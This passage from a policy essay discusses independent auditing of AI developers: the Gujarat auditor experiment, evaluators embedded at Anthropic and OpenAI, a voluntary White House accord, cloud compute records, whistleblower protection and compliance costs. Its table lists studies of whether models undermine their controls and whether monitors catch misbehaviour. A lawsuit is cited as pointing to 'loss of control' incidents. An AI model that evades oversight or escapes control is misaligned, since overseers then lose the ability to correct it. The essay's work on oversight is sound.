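Pollution control offers the best evidence on that question. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had chosen and paid their own environmental auditors, who typically reported emissions just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

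For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. Together, the changes made a largely useless audit fairly reliable, but the researchers made several at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

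AI companies still use something closer to the old Gujarat system. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts are worried because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that evaluators working inside AI companies should have no other significant commercial business with those companies. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who wrote about avoision with Yew and Marino, calls funding the central problem.

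A central fund would be easy to copy for AI audits, but repeat measurements would not. Inspectors in Gujarat could put another instrument in the same chimney, whereas an inspector who repeats a dangerous-capability test with better tools may get a higher score even if the first auditor did nothing wrong. Compute audits would be closer to the Gujarat case because both auditors could work from the same records.

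### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests run shortly before release come too late to catch risks from models a company already uses internally. An evaluator on site could see a strong unreleased model or learn that staff had stopped a test early, which an audit of the finished model can miss.

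On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A company that ignored the accord would face no penalty under it, but would risk embarrassment and perhaps a complaint to consumer protection officials that it had misled the public.

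The accord may still have had some effect. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work supports its commitments under the accord. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI did not mention. A vague accord can let a company cite an easier standard than its own earlier promise.

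The table gives the published terms at both companies.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access; publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
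| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls | Six staff for four months; may publicly explain its limits |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings |

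METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. Anthropic can't veto its conclusions, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. That right is valuable because outsiders at least learn that something was withheld. But Reuters reports that Anthropic does not show METR customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without the architecture, METR probably can't make a design-based estimate of training compute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists compute and training information among the things too commercially sensitive to publish. Evaluators may therefore learn more about a model's dangers than about the training compute that determines its legal duties.

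At OpenAI, the assessments mostly concern how models behave and whether monitors notice misbehaviour. No published description of them includes checking whether OpenAI assigned a model the right capability level. Access to staff is also narrower. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

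These limits have ordinary explanations, since companies must protect their own and their customers' secrets, and the programmes are new. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats evaluators' right to describe its limits publicly as essential to the agreement. If evaluators use that right, readers can judge how much a favourable report is worth.

### Cloud records and whistleblowers

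Some evidence lies outside the company's control. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which are most of the inputs to the hardware-based estimate. If its records showed 10,000 H100s rented for 30 days, as in the earlier example, a developer that reported 5 × 10^24 FLOP for training would be implying utilisation of about 20 per cent, and would have to explain why it was so low or what else the chips were doing.

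Outside reports can greatly reduce understatement. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied random audits of Danish taxpayers. They found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks reported to the tax authority, but a great deal on income that people reported themselves. The French payroll records similarly exposed understated head counts.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A domestic version would miss several of the largest developers, which own their data centres. A developer could also divide its work among providers, and cloud customers would object to providers telling officials about their computing. Cloud reports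 would therefore be most useful for checking medium-sized developers, which rent their chips and are the most likely to be near a threshold.

Chip records can show that a figure is false, but not why a developer chose it. Employees may know the reason, for example because they attended the meeting where someone proposed keeping a run below a legal threshold. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. Those companies have reason to complain, because a developer that hides its training compute can leave them with duties they didn't expect. A competitor might also complain out of self-interest, so the AI Office would still need documents to back up a complaint.

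A dispute at OpenAI shows why whistleblowers need protection. In October the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even if that fear is unfounded, it could keep information from evaluators.

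Lawsuits can force companies to disclose documents that no employee leaks. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI can contest that claim in court, where both sides can demand records. A lawsuit also made public the AGI definition in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

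### What the remedies cost

Fixed compliance costs burden small developers most. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000 and one of 10^26 about $70 million. If compliance cost $400,000, it would add 57 per cent to the cost of the smaller run and less than 1 per cent to that of the larger. Full audits for everyone would therefore protect the largest companies from competition. Requiring developers to file three or four numbers, and inspecting a few developers at random, would cost small developers much less and still make false reporting risky.

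If a company publishes its training compute and data, its rivals can learn from them. A regulator or an evaluator bound to confidentiality can check the same information without exposing it to rivals, but safety planners outside government then have to trust someone else's conclusion. Officials could publish a range for the training compute, such as "between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations", which would give planners most of what they need while revealing fairly little to competitors.

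Checks can discourage honest testing, as Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of product risks suggests. The most direct remedy is to require particular tests and penalise developers that skip them. Regulators could also be more lenient about results a company reports voluntarily than about results they find themselves. Neither measure would help much with tests that nobody has thought to require.

Each new indicator also gives developers another measure to manipulate. For example, a company could advertise how many outside evaluators it admits while keeping each one's task narrow. Regulators can reduce this manipulation by comparing records that are hard to falsify together, such as chip records, electricity bills and financial accounts, and by randomly selecting some of the companies and models they check.
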